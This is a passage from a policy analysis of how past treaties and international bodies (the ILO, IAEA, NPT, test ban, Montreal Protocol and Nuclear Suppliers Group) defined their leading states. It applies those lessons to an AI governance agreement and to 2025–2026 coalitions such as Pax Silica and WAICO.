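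A government without a vote can also have other rights. Under INFCIRC/158, if a dispute involves the agency, the United States and Taiwan, each appoints one arbitrator, and the tribunal's rulings bind all three. The rules the agreement incorporates let Taiwan object to individual inspectors, which would matter a great deal if the agency employed Chinese nationals. An AI version of the agreement could add a right for Taiwan to speak whenever the agency discussed a Taiwanese factory.

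With those protections, Taiwan would probably accept inspection even without a vote on the council. A halt might also require limits on how many chips TSMC may make, or for whom, and any Taiwanese government is very unlikely to let a council with a Chinese veto and no Taiwanese member set them. If the founders want such limits, they will need either to give Taiwan a vote on them or to have the United States negotiate them with Taiwan separately, offering compensation and probably some assurance about the island's defence. That assurance would be the hardest part to reconcile with China's membership.

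## How earlier treaties defined the leading states

Whatever the founders decide about Taiwan, they need a clause defining the leading states. Treaty drafters have written such clauses since 1919, mostly using one of five techniques. Some let a council choose the leading states every few years. Others set a date by which a state had to have taken a given step, listed the states by name, or brought the treaty into force once its members held a given share of some total. Nuclear exporters used the fifth technique, which was to choose one another.

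An ideal clause would let outsiders check which states qualify, leave little room for dispute, prevent any one state from delaying the others, and stay accurate as circumstances change. Each of the five techniques fails to meet at least one of these criteria.

### The ILO's eight industrial states

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 to set labour standards, reserved eight of the 12 government seats on its Governing Body for the members "of the chief industrial importance". Britain had first wanted permanent seats for the five main victors of the First World War. Belgium's delegate objected that winning a war did not qualify a state for such a seat, and the negotiators settled on industrial importance instead. The Treaty of Versailles set no measure of industrial importance, but gave the Council of the League of Nations power to decide disputes.

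In *The Development Dichotomy*, Gidney uses the archives to reconstruct the seven indicators that a committee in London chose. Four measured size: the number of industrial workers, the horsepower used in industry, the length of railway track and the tonnage of the merchant fleet. The other three were relative: industrial workers as a share of the population, horsepower per head, and railway track per square kilometre. The top state on each indicator received 100 points, and the others received a proportional score. The committee then doubled the points for workers, horsepower and shipping.

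The committee did not use this index to fill the first eight seats. Its British member admitted that the committee had lacked the data and had picked states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". It chose Switzerland for its historic role in labour regulation, and Japan partly because it was a great power. When the United States stayed out of the ILO, the Governing Body temporarily gave the American seat to Denmark, although several states ranked higher.

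India objected within days. It was a British colony with its own ILO membership, and a British cabinet minister appointed its delegates, so a seat for India would also have been a second seat for the British Empire. The American delegate had opposed seats for India and Canada for that reason.

India also had a good statistical case, but it depended heavily on how the committee added up the points. The table uses 1921 figures, which omit the United States. The last column shows each score without the doubling.

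| | Workers | Horsepower | Shipping | Railways | Three relative indicators | Official score | Score without doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 38.4 | 31.1 | 16.3 | 24.4 | 59.2 | 254 | 169 |
| India | 61.5 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 92.3 | 13.8 | 252 | 179 |
| Switzerland | 7.6 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 176.4 | 214 | 199 |
| Norway | 2.6 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 150.9 | 207 | 182 |

Japan came seventh and India eighth in the official scoring. Without the doubling, Switzerland and Norway would have taken the last two seats, leaving no Asian state among the Governing Body's eight. The committee also considered adding up each state's ranks on the indicators instead of its points. India came eleventh by that method, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands.

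The Indian delegation attacked the relative indicators with a joke about a model state in the garden of the Palais des Nations. The state would have almost no railway and only two inhabitants, one of them an industrial worker, yet would rank fourth in the world. That ranking is roughly right, because full marks on the three relative indicators came to 300 points and Canada, in fourth place, had 291.

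The Indian delegation also disputed who counted as an industrial worker. It claimed 20 million, but the ILO left out artisans and most farm workers and arrived at 8 million. In August 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the ILO could regulate farm labour, and India then claimed 12 million industrial and 25.8 million agricultural workers. The statistician Corrado Gini had proposed eight new indicators, including migration and foreign trade, but too few governments could supply the figures, so the committee kept the old indicators.

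In September 1922 the League Council gave seats to India and Canada and removed Denmark and Switzerland. The Council reported that political considerations had to count as well as statistics. The French member conceded that the man in the street would think India a greater industrial state than Sweden. India, a large contributor, had also threatened to reduce its payments. According to the New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922), India owed 65 of the 944 units into which the League had just divided its costs, against 95 for Britain. Still, the eight states named in a press report that October, *League of Nations*, were the top eight by the official score. They were Germany, Britain, France, Belgium, India, Canada, Italy and Japan.

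Once India and Canada had seats, they defended them. Within weeks a reform commission proposed cutting the eight seats to six, because only the last two were in dispute, but the ILO's conference voted 62 to 8 to keep all eight. Gidney recounts that the ILO changed its indicators several times and in 1983 settled on nominal gross domestic product. The organisation now has ten such seats, held by Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. GDP is a crude measure of industry, but governments already publish it for other purposes and can't easily redefine it to win a seat.

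An AI index would lead to the same disputes. Counting researchers per head, for example, would favour Switzerland and Singapore, so the choice between relative and absolute measures would again determine which states got the last few seats.

### Reactors and uranium on the IAEA Board

The IAEA Statute of 1957 defined the leading states by both their capability and their control of inputs. The outgoing Board of Governors designated the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and the Statute described that technology as "including" the output of source materials. The Board also designated the most advanced member from each region that had none of the five. Source materials are chiefly uranium and thorium, so a state's mines counted as well as its reactors and laboratories. In AI terms, this definition combines the frontier-laboratory test with the chokepoint test.

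*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the arguments behind this wording. Belgium, which then ruled the uranium-rich Congo, argued that producers were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without their material. Egypt thought that states claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. India feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation". Israel complained that no other major organisation chose its governing body by such a tortuous method.

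The uranium producers were not satisfied with the word "including", so the Statute gave them two more seats, which Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal shared by rotation. Its drafters evidently did not expect a state with uranium but a modest nuclear programme to win a place under the combined formula. The Netherlands could face the same problem on an AI council, because members might agree that ASML is indispensable and still rank half a dozen other countries as more advanced in AI. Founders who want the Netherlands on the council should therefore create separate seats for suppliers. Those seats may not last, though. An amendment that took effect in 1973, when uranium was no longer scarce, abolished the producers' category.

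The combined formula failed most visibly over South Africa, which had held the African seat from the start. In 1976 the General Conference, where every member has a vote, pressed the Board to reconsider South Africa's seat. South Africa's reply, *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), which the IAEA circulated, argued that the Board could consider only nuclear technology, source materials and location, and that "no other criteria are relevant". In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead.

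South Africa was almost certainly right about the text, but the members who objected to apartheid had the votes. South Africa mined uranium on a large scale, had developed its own enrichment process and was building a power station, and nobody argued that Egypt was further ahead. At the next General Conference its delegate said that the Board had "acted illegally and in violation of the Agency's Statute", according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1978). In the same speech the delegate denied any intention to develop a nuclear explosive, but South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built six bombs. South Africa returned to the Board after apartheid ended, and its government's news agency, in *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors*, calls it one of the "permanent members". The Statute provides only for designation each year. In practice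 most designated states keep their seats, and an American delegate remarked around 1970 that the Board already had 11 permanent members in all but name.

Several governments tried to make the formula more precise. In 1982 Spain proposed to designate the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, based on figures that the IAEA would verify. The number of seats would grow with the agency's membership, and Spain expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987. The rule was clear, but it ignored uranium and research, and most developing countries wanted more elected seats instead. A working group then compared six ways of dividing seats, using factors such as population, nuclear power, research and uranium production, and concluded in 1988 that no single factor was enough.

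In the 1990s an expert group drew up a longer list of indicators. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) prints them under seven headings. They include the number of power reactors, generating capacity in total and per head, uranium output, patents, and food irradiation. The experts thought some indicators could be measured with statistics and others needed a yes-or-no answer. They saw no good way to measure a state's commitment to nuclear disarmament, and they disagreed on whether to count membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on how to weight the indicators. The Board's chairman suggested using the list as guidance without weights, but the ILO's experience shows that an unweighted list settles little.

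Informal promises proved less reliable than vague criteria. South Africa and others believed that the negotiators of 1956 had reached a gentlemen's agreement to give Africa and the Middle East an extra elected seat. The text did not mention such an agreement, and at the first election the region's second candidate, Morocco, lost. In 1961 the General Conference voted to add seats to improve the region's representation, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. A government that gives up a written claim to a seat on an AI council in return for an informal understanding risks a similar result.

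The IAEA has also found it hard to change the number of seats on its Board. In 1999 members approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but it was still not in force in 2026. Two-thirds of all members must accept it, and 90 percent of those voting must approve a list that assigns every member to a region, which raises the question of where Israel belongs. Adding a seat for China was much easier, partly because no member had to leave. The Board recommended an extra designated place for China without any discussion in 1984, and China took the seat that year, although the IAEA's *Statute* dates the corresponding amendment to December 1989.

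### Elections to the aviation council

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) decides by vote which states count as leading. Every three years its assembly elects a council and must give adequate representation to "the States of chief importance in air transport", to the states that contribute most to "facilities for international civil air navigation", and to regions that would otherwise be missing. These categories separate users from suppliers more cleanly than the IAEA's formula does, and a state that runs important radar and air traffic services can win a seat without a big airline.

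The convention sets no measure for any of this. In 2022 Russia ran for the council as a state of chief importance and fell six votes short of a majority. It still had one of the world's larger aviation industries, but it had invaded Ukraine and kept hundreds of aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. It failed again in 2025. Elections let members punish a leading state without denying that it is one. That may be good for an aviation council, but an AI agency that voted out China or the United States could lose access to the laboratories it was meant to inspect.

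An AI version of periodic designation, closest to the IAEA's, might read:

> Every three years the outgoing council shall designate the six members most advanced in artificial intelligence, including the production of AI chips and of the memory and machines needed to make them.

The United States and China would qualify under almost any reading, and the argument would be over the other four. No state could delay the treaty by refusing to sign, because the clause doesn't name any state whose signature is required. The founders would mainly have to decide whether they trust the council to apply the clause. If they don't, they should write the measure and its weights into the text and let a court settle disputes.

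### A nuclear explosion before 1967

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire such weapons.

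Nobody has seriously disputed who the five are, because nuclear tests are hard to hide and governments had announced theirs. The cutoff date was 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could qualify by rushing a test. The definition also applied to states that had not joined the treaty. France and China stayed out until 1992 but still counted as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty could take effect without them in 1970 because only Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other states had to ratify it.

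The drawback of such a clear definition is that the category cannot grow without an amendment, which would need the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA Board. India tested a device in 1974 and could join only by promising to give up nuclear weapons, which it has refused to do. Pakistan and Israel also stayed outside, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that the NPT has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But the paper considers even one outsider building superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so by its standard the NPT's record would not be good enough for an AI treaty.

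For AI, the clause might say:

> For the purposes of this Agreement, a frontier-training state is one in which a developer completed a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 January 2026.

A cutoff date in the past would keep a fixed compute threshold, measured in FLOP, from admitting more states each year. But a training run, unlike a nuclear test, produces no blast that other states can detect. Developers have largely stopped publishing how much compute they use, so a government could exaggerate its country's runs to gain the status or stay silent about them to avoid the duties. The founders would therefore have to examine records before opening the treaty for signature. A run may also use data centres in two countries, which would make it harder to assign to one state than a nuclear test.

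An AI power's status would also become outdated faster than a nuclear power's. A state that had the bomb in 1967 is still dangerous if it has kept it, but a state whose only frontier AI company closed in 2027 would keep its privileges for no good reason. A cut-off date therefore suits lasting duties, such as opening old training records to inspectors, better than it suits seats on a council.

### Forty-four names in a test ban

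The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect 180 days after ratification by "all States listed in Annex 2". The annex lists 44 states. Each was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, formally took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in at least one of two IAEA tables, one of power reactors and the other of research reactors.

This procedure was objective, but it produced some odd results. The list included Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because it had a small research reactor in Kinshasa, though few people thought it was about to test a bomb. It included Slovakia but left out the Czech Republic, which had four large power reactors but was not a member of the conference. Britain, China and Russia mainly wanted to make sure that India, Pakistan and Israel were bound, and a list based on reactors achieved this without singling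 them out.

India objected to a treaty that could not take effect for anyone without its signature, and it also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It has never signed, nor have Pakistan and North Korea. The United States signed, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are therefore missing, and each of these states can cite another's absence as its reason to wait.

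The list can't be updated either, because the treaty allows amendments only after it takes effect. The United Arab Emirates has since built four power reactors but isn't on the list. The treaty is still useful because a preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. But the commission can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

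A list doesn't have to give everyone on it a veto. The IAEA's own Statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any two of those five could have stayed out, and the IAEA dates the Statute's entry into force to July 1957, nine months after its approval. An AI agreement could borrow that rule:

> This Agreement shall enter into force when China, the United States and any three of the following have ratified it: France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

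This clause gives vetoes to only two states. A halt on frontier training needs both, so each already has a veto in practice, and the clause would only make it formal. The test ban treaty gave the same power to states such as Peru and Zaire, whose absence would have done little harm. The clause would also leave out Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize as a state. Founders would need to review the names every few years, because a list drawn up in 2026 could be out of date by 2030.

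### Two-thirds of the world's CFCs

A treaty can set a share threshold instead of naming the leading states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the gases that damage the ozone layer, was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties representing "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption" of the gases had ratified it. By the deadline, 29 countries and the European Community had ratified it, representing about 82 percent of consumption. The proposed middle-power agreement on AI uses the same basic method and would take effect at 20 percent of the world's GDP and population.

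If an agreement's threshold is a share q of the total, a state or group can block it only by holding more than 1 − q. With a two-thirds threshold, that is more than a third of the total. Late in the ozone talks, the United States wanted a 90 percent threshold, which would have allowed a single country with a little over a tenth of consumption to stop the treaty.

The Information Technology Agreement set a high threshold. In December 1996, 29 governments meeting in Singapore agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and other electronics, provided that participants with "approximately 90 per cent of world trade" in these goods had accepted by April 1997. The first group accounted for only about 83 percent. Other countries then joined, including India and Malaysia, and the total passed 92 percent by the deadline.

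These thresholds differ because the treaties treated outsiders differently. Members of the electronics agreement had to extend the lower tariffs to all members of the World Trade Organization, so a large exporter that stayed out would have benefited without cutting its own tariffs. Members of the ozone treaty had to stop trading the gases with outsiders, which made staying out expensive, so the treaty could safely start with less of the world taking part. An AI agreement that cut outsiders off from chips could use the ozone treaty's lower threshold. One that only required members to test their models carefully would need more of the industry at the start, because developers elsewhere could avoid the expense of testing and still sell to everyone.

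Both agreements left some room for dispute, since one refers to estimated consumption and the other to an approximate share. It hardly mattered for ozone, where ratifications exceeded the threshold by about 15 percentage points. The ozone treaty also used 1986 figures, which governments could no longer influence by the time they signed in September 1987. In AI a base year would have to be just as recent, and it would still age quickly:

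> This Agreement shall enter into force once states hosting two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity on 31 December 2026, as estimated by the Secretariat in H100-equivalents, have ratified it.

Under this wording, the United States alone could block the agreement, because it hosts far more than a third. The estimate would matter more for deciding how many other states had to join than for the US position.

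A share threshold determines when an agreement takes effect, but not what it covers. The electronics agreement went 18 years without a major extension of its product list, although the industry changed greatly in that time. The ozone treaty did better because its parties could tighten the limits without a new treaty. At first, this required the votes of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. Shares had helped to get the treaty started, but developing countries would not accept them for long as a condition in votes, so in 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption condition with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries.

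### Suppliers who chose one another

After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, seven governments began meeting privately in London: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose membership no treaty defined. They came because they could sell reactors, fuel or sensitive equipment, and because a sale by any one could undermine the others' restraint. By the time the group published its export guidelines in 1978, it had 15 members, including the Netherlands.

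One encouraging part of this history is that governments that disagreed about much else still agreed on what not to sell. The United States and the Soviet Union sat in the same small group during the Cold War, and France took part although it had refused to join the NPT. The guidelines were not legally binding, so no parliament had to ratify them and no holdout could delay them.

The weaknesses of the Nuclear Suppliers Group showed over the following decades. Developing countries complained that a secret club was restricting their access to technology. The members did not hold another plenary meeting until March 1991, just after the Gulf War. The group now has 48 members and publishes the factors it considers when a state applies, such as the ability to supply listed goods and a working system of export controls. But it admits new members by consensus, and China and a few others have kept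 India out since it applied in 2016, officially because India has not signed the NPT. In 2008, the group had exempted India from some of its rules after heavy American pressure, so the published factors clearly don't fully determine how it treats a state. Niger and Namibia, two important uranium producers, have never been members.

The chip industry suits this technique better than the nuclear trade did, because so few countries control each step. An informal text might begin:

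> The participating governments have companies that supply AI chips or the memory, materials and machines needed to make them. These governments will license exports under the guidelines below and will admit further suppliers by a two-thirds vote.

The two-thirds vote would prevent one founder from permanently excluding a rival. It would not help a coalition that wants to halt training, because such a coalition must restrain the biggest chip users as well as the suppliers. China was useful to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it joined in 2004, because it exported reactors. But it exports few advanced AI chips, and a group of chip suppliers would meet mostly to decide what to sell it.

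### Status and starting rules

| Technique | Room for dispute over who counts | Who can delay the start | How the group changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic designation | Large, unless the text fixes the measure | Nobody | At each designation, though incumbents rarely leave |
| Cut-off date | Almost none if the event is public | Nobody | It doesn't |
| Named list | None | Each state whose ratification is essential | By amendment |
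| Share threshold | Small if the data are good | Any state or group with more than the remaining share | Founders can choose a new base year for a new agreement |
| Selection by suppliers | Large | Nobody | By decision of the members |

In the table, designation, a cut-off date and selection by suppliers determine which states have a special status, while a share threshold and the test ban's list determine when an agreement takes effect. Drafters get into trouble when they unintentionally use one rule for both purposes. The test ban's negotiators wanted to bind a few states that might build bombs, but ended up giving 44 governments control over when the treaty takes effect.

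The NPT used a date to define the nuclear-weapon states and separately required ratification by three named governments and 40 others to enter into force. If an AI agreement also separates the two questions, a long dispute over whether Britain or South Korea is a leading state need not delay inspections. The ILO held its conferences and adopted labour conventions during the nearly three years the League Council took to decide India's case.

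## Whom AI coalitions have admitted so far

The governments that formed AI coalitions in 2025 and 2026 chose partners by invitation, much as the nuclear suppliers did. They used none of the definitions of a leading state given above and published no test that an outsider could apply. Their membership lists give some indication of where governments draw the line, but they include only the states that accepted. The Netherlands, for example, stayed out of the main American coalition for half a year while the United States urged it to join.

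### The 18 partners of January 2025

The most explicit list came from an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier, which could import advanced AI chips with few restrictions, had 18 US partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could import almost none. The rest were in the middle tier, where most imports counted towards a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years.

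The administration said that the 18 top-tier destinations protected sensitive technology well and had technology industries aligned with American security and foreign policy interests. It did not require them to be strong in AI. New Zealand was in the top tier although it passes none of the three tests, while Israel, where Nvidia and Intel design chips, was in the middle tier with Poland and several other NATO members. Still, the top tier included every friendly government with a strong claim to control a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. It could include Taiwan because an export rule can name a destination without calling it a state.

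India, Singapore and the UAE resented a rule that would have kept them at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

### Pax Silica grows from seven members to 25 or more

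Seven months later the State Department launched Pax Silica. Its aim was to unite the countries that host the world's most advanced technology companies, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no such requirement, though the stated aim resembles a loose version of the frontier-laboratory test. Its signatories promise to work with "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices" and to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology. They mention parts of the supply chain ranging from frontier models and semiconductors to transport, mineral refining and energy, and almost any country could claim a place in one of them.

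| When they signed | New signatories | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February | India | 10 |
| March | Sweden | 11 |
| April and May | Finland, Norway, Philippines | 14 |
| Late June | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
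| 31 July | Italy | 25 |

Published accounts disagree about several of these dates. NE Global counted the Netherlands and the UAE among the first signatories. The Atlantic Council gave the December total as eleven, but the count reached eleven only when Sweden signed in March. Two days after the ceremony, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), named seven signatories. Qatar became the eighth on 12 January, according to MeriTalk.

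The Dutch attended the December summit but did not sign. In the spring the Atlantic Council reported that they had chosen to remain a "nonsignatory partner" despite continued American overtures. In June, however, Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, signed in Washington. The announcement by the Government of the Netherlands (2026) dates his decision to 23 July. This must be a mistake for 23 June, because the announcement also mentions that the European Commission intended to sign soon, and the Commission announced its own signature on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

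The differing totals are fairly easy to reconcile. At the June summit Helberg, who runs the initiative, gave a figure of 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). He was probably counting only countries, which excludes the Commission, and he did not name El Salvador among the new members. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) includes both and gives a total of 24. Adding Italy makes 25, the August figure in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). A later count of 27 adds Paraguay and Portugal and dates their signatures to June, but Tanner and colleagues do not list either among that month's new partners. The two countries may have signed only a looser text.

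That looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement, is a declaration in favour of innovation that 35 governments signed at the June summit. Others fall between the two groups. Estonia became an "observer state" on 25 June, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), Canada attended the first summit as a guest, and Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. Although France is home to Mistral, it has not signed in its own name. The Commission signed for the EU as a whole.

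### What test admits Panama and Costa Rica?

Neither country is home to a frontier developer or has a significant share of the world's AI chips. Panama contributes its ports and canal. The State Department wants to test a system there that would verify the origin of shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed trusted ones through customs. It offered up to $50 million for the work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), and the money could also cover later expansion to other countries. By mid-November there was no public sign of an award.

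The canal fails the first two conditions for a chokepoint. Ships can take a longer route, goods can cross the United States by rail, and the most valuable chips usually travel by air. Even if the canal's operators had to ration passage, AI companies could outbid most other users, as they could for helium.

Costa Rica has a better connection to chips, though it is fading. Intel has assembled and tested processors there on and off since the late 1990s, but announced in July 2025 that it would move this work to Vietnam and Malaysia. A test based on chip packaging would therefore have favoured those two countries, yet of the three, only Costa Rica signed the declaration.

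The only test that admits both Panama and Costa Rica is roughly that a state could be useful somewhere in a very broadly defined supply chain and that its government wants to work with Washington. Nearly every state meets the first condition, so selection depends mostly on the second. Lithuania is considering membership on similar terms. *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), a note by the Office of the Government of Lithuania, describes an American offer to "like-minded" states and mentions the country's laser industry as a possible beneficiary of membership, not as a condition of entry.

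Washington can apply a loose test because it gives up so little by admitting a member. The declaration is not binding, and signing it brings no vote, so Panama's arrival did not reduce anyone's influence. Membership has not brought much guaranteed money either. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The founders of an agency with inspectors and a voting council would have much stronger reasons to be strict, so Pax Silica is limited evidence of how they would choose members.

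### The ten signatories in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. These were the first ten signatories of Pax Silica. Sweden, the eleventh, did not sign. The State Department seems to have chosen this inner group by the date each country joined Pax Silica.

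Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the ten signatories agreed on a common description of what they want to protect. It covers sensitive technologies, including software, materials and manufacturing knowledge that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It also covers critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories called for stronger enforcement of their own national protections and proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

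Nothing in the declaration obliges a signatory to refuse a particular sale. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no new trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and that any specific measure depends on later decisions by each government.

The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission did not sign in San Francisco. Commentary from late November still counted ten signatories, so they had probably not signed by then, though they may have signed later without publicity. Their absence matters if the group's aim is to protect sensitive technology. Of the five founders that Belfield thought a chip agreement would need, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed. The Dutch were opposing the MATCH Act in Congress at the time, which may have made them reluctant to join a promise to enforce technology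 controls. An invitation list limited to early members would explain their absence just as well.

The ten also show how far American preferences moved in less than two years. Five of Washington's nine partners in San Francisco (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the middle tier of the January 2025 export rule. Only ten of the 18 partners favoured by that rule had signed the original Pax Silica declaration by August 2026. The change partly reflects a different purpose. The export rule was meant to keep chips from leaking to China, and the UAE looked like a risk. Pax Silica also needs investment, which makes the UAE an obvious partner.

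### WAICO and the letter to 35 governments

China's organisation, WAICO, has a very different membership. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A month later it had 38 members, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited in Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

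Beijing presents WAICO as open to all, and analysts describe it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. It does not claim to be a group of leading states, so it would be unfair to criticize it for failing the three tests. China easily passes the frontier-laboratory test, but none of the six countries named above does. If WAICO's members agreed on safety standards for frontier training, they could bind China's developers but few others.

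Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO soon afterwards. In August Reuters reported that American officials had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement they could not belong to both camps. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's main line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated and did not name China. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first.

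Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, and it was still on lists of Pax Silica signatories in November. Some lists now name Singapore as a WAICO member too. If they are right, Washington invited a WAICO member to San Francisco three months after drafting the letter, and is less strict in practice than on paper.

Beijing objects to such groupings in principle. At the Shanghai summit in July, Xi Jinping called AI development "a symphony of international cooperation" and argued that no single country should monopolise it. After the San Francisco signing, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten of building an "exclusive small circle". It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive members' companies of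 a market, and that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone.

Washington does not seem to have replied to the commentary. It argues more generally that no country can secure these supply chains alone and that partners should reduce dependencies that others could exploit. The December 2025 declaration also objects to overcapacity and dumping, which are long-standing American complaints about Chinese industry, but it does not name China. On this view, the coalition is a response to coercion, and China's restrictions on rare earths make that somewhat more plausible.

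China's objection is weak against Pax Silica, which sets no rules for how anyone develops AI. It would be much stronger against a founding coalition that grew out of Pax Silica and then wrote safety rules for the world. China has also helped keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which makes its appeal to the principle less credible.

### Companies as signatories in Paris

France tried another way of choosing members in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines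 or common limits on risk.

Admitting companies lets a coalition reach developers whose home government refuses to join. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to test their models regardless of the US government's view of the text. But either company could stop keeping its promise, and the US government, the only one with full legal power over both, has promised nothing. The Paris Call therefore includes some frontier developers but not the state that could bind them. That makes it not much use for a halt, though it could help spread good testing practice.

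### Capability or alignment?

On the capability reading of Pax Silica, Washington assembled the states that the AI supply chain needs. The Atlantic Council makes this case member by member: Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, Israel and Britain design chips, Sweden makes 5G equipment, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and capital. At least three members have pledged money through their sovereign wealth funds. The Atlantic Council expected any new member to fill a particular gap.

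This explains why the Netherlands was courted and why the Gulf states, which are neither democracies nor traditionally among Washington's closest allies, joined early. It explains the June newcomers much less well. Only four of the 25 signatories clearly qualify as AI powers by the tests in the earlier sections. The United States passes all three tests, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands pass the chokepoint test. Germany, Britain and the EU have arguable claims, the UAE may acquire one if it builds what it has announced, and the other 17 have none.

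India's entry comes closest to testing whether admission depends on a state's capabilities or on its relations with Washington. When India was left out in December 2025, the United States was charging a 50 percent tariff on many Indian goods, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. The two governments announced a trade deal in early February 2026, and India joined on 20 February. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Indian media had seen the grouping as mainly about semiconductors, while the State Department insisted that it had always been more about AI. India's position in both fields had not changed in those ten weeks, nor had the engineers and mineral processing that the Atlantic Council gives as its contribution, but its relations with Washington had.

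The Latin American members fit the same pattern. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama all joined under governments on good terms with the Trump administration. Argentina and Chile have lithium, but El Salvador has no obvious role in the AI supply chain. Mexico assembles AI servers for the American market and Brazil has some of the world's largest rare earth reserves, yet neither signed, and Brazil joined WAICO. Mexico may have declined an invitation or never received one, so this is weaker evidence than the Indian case.

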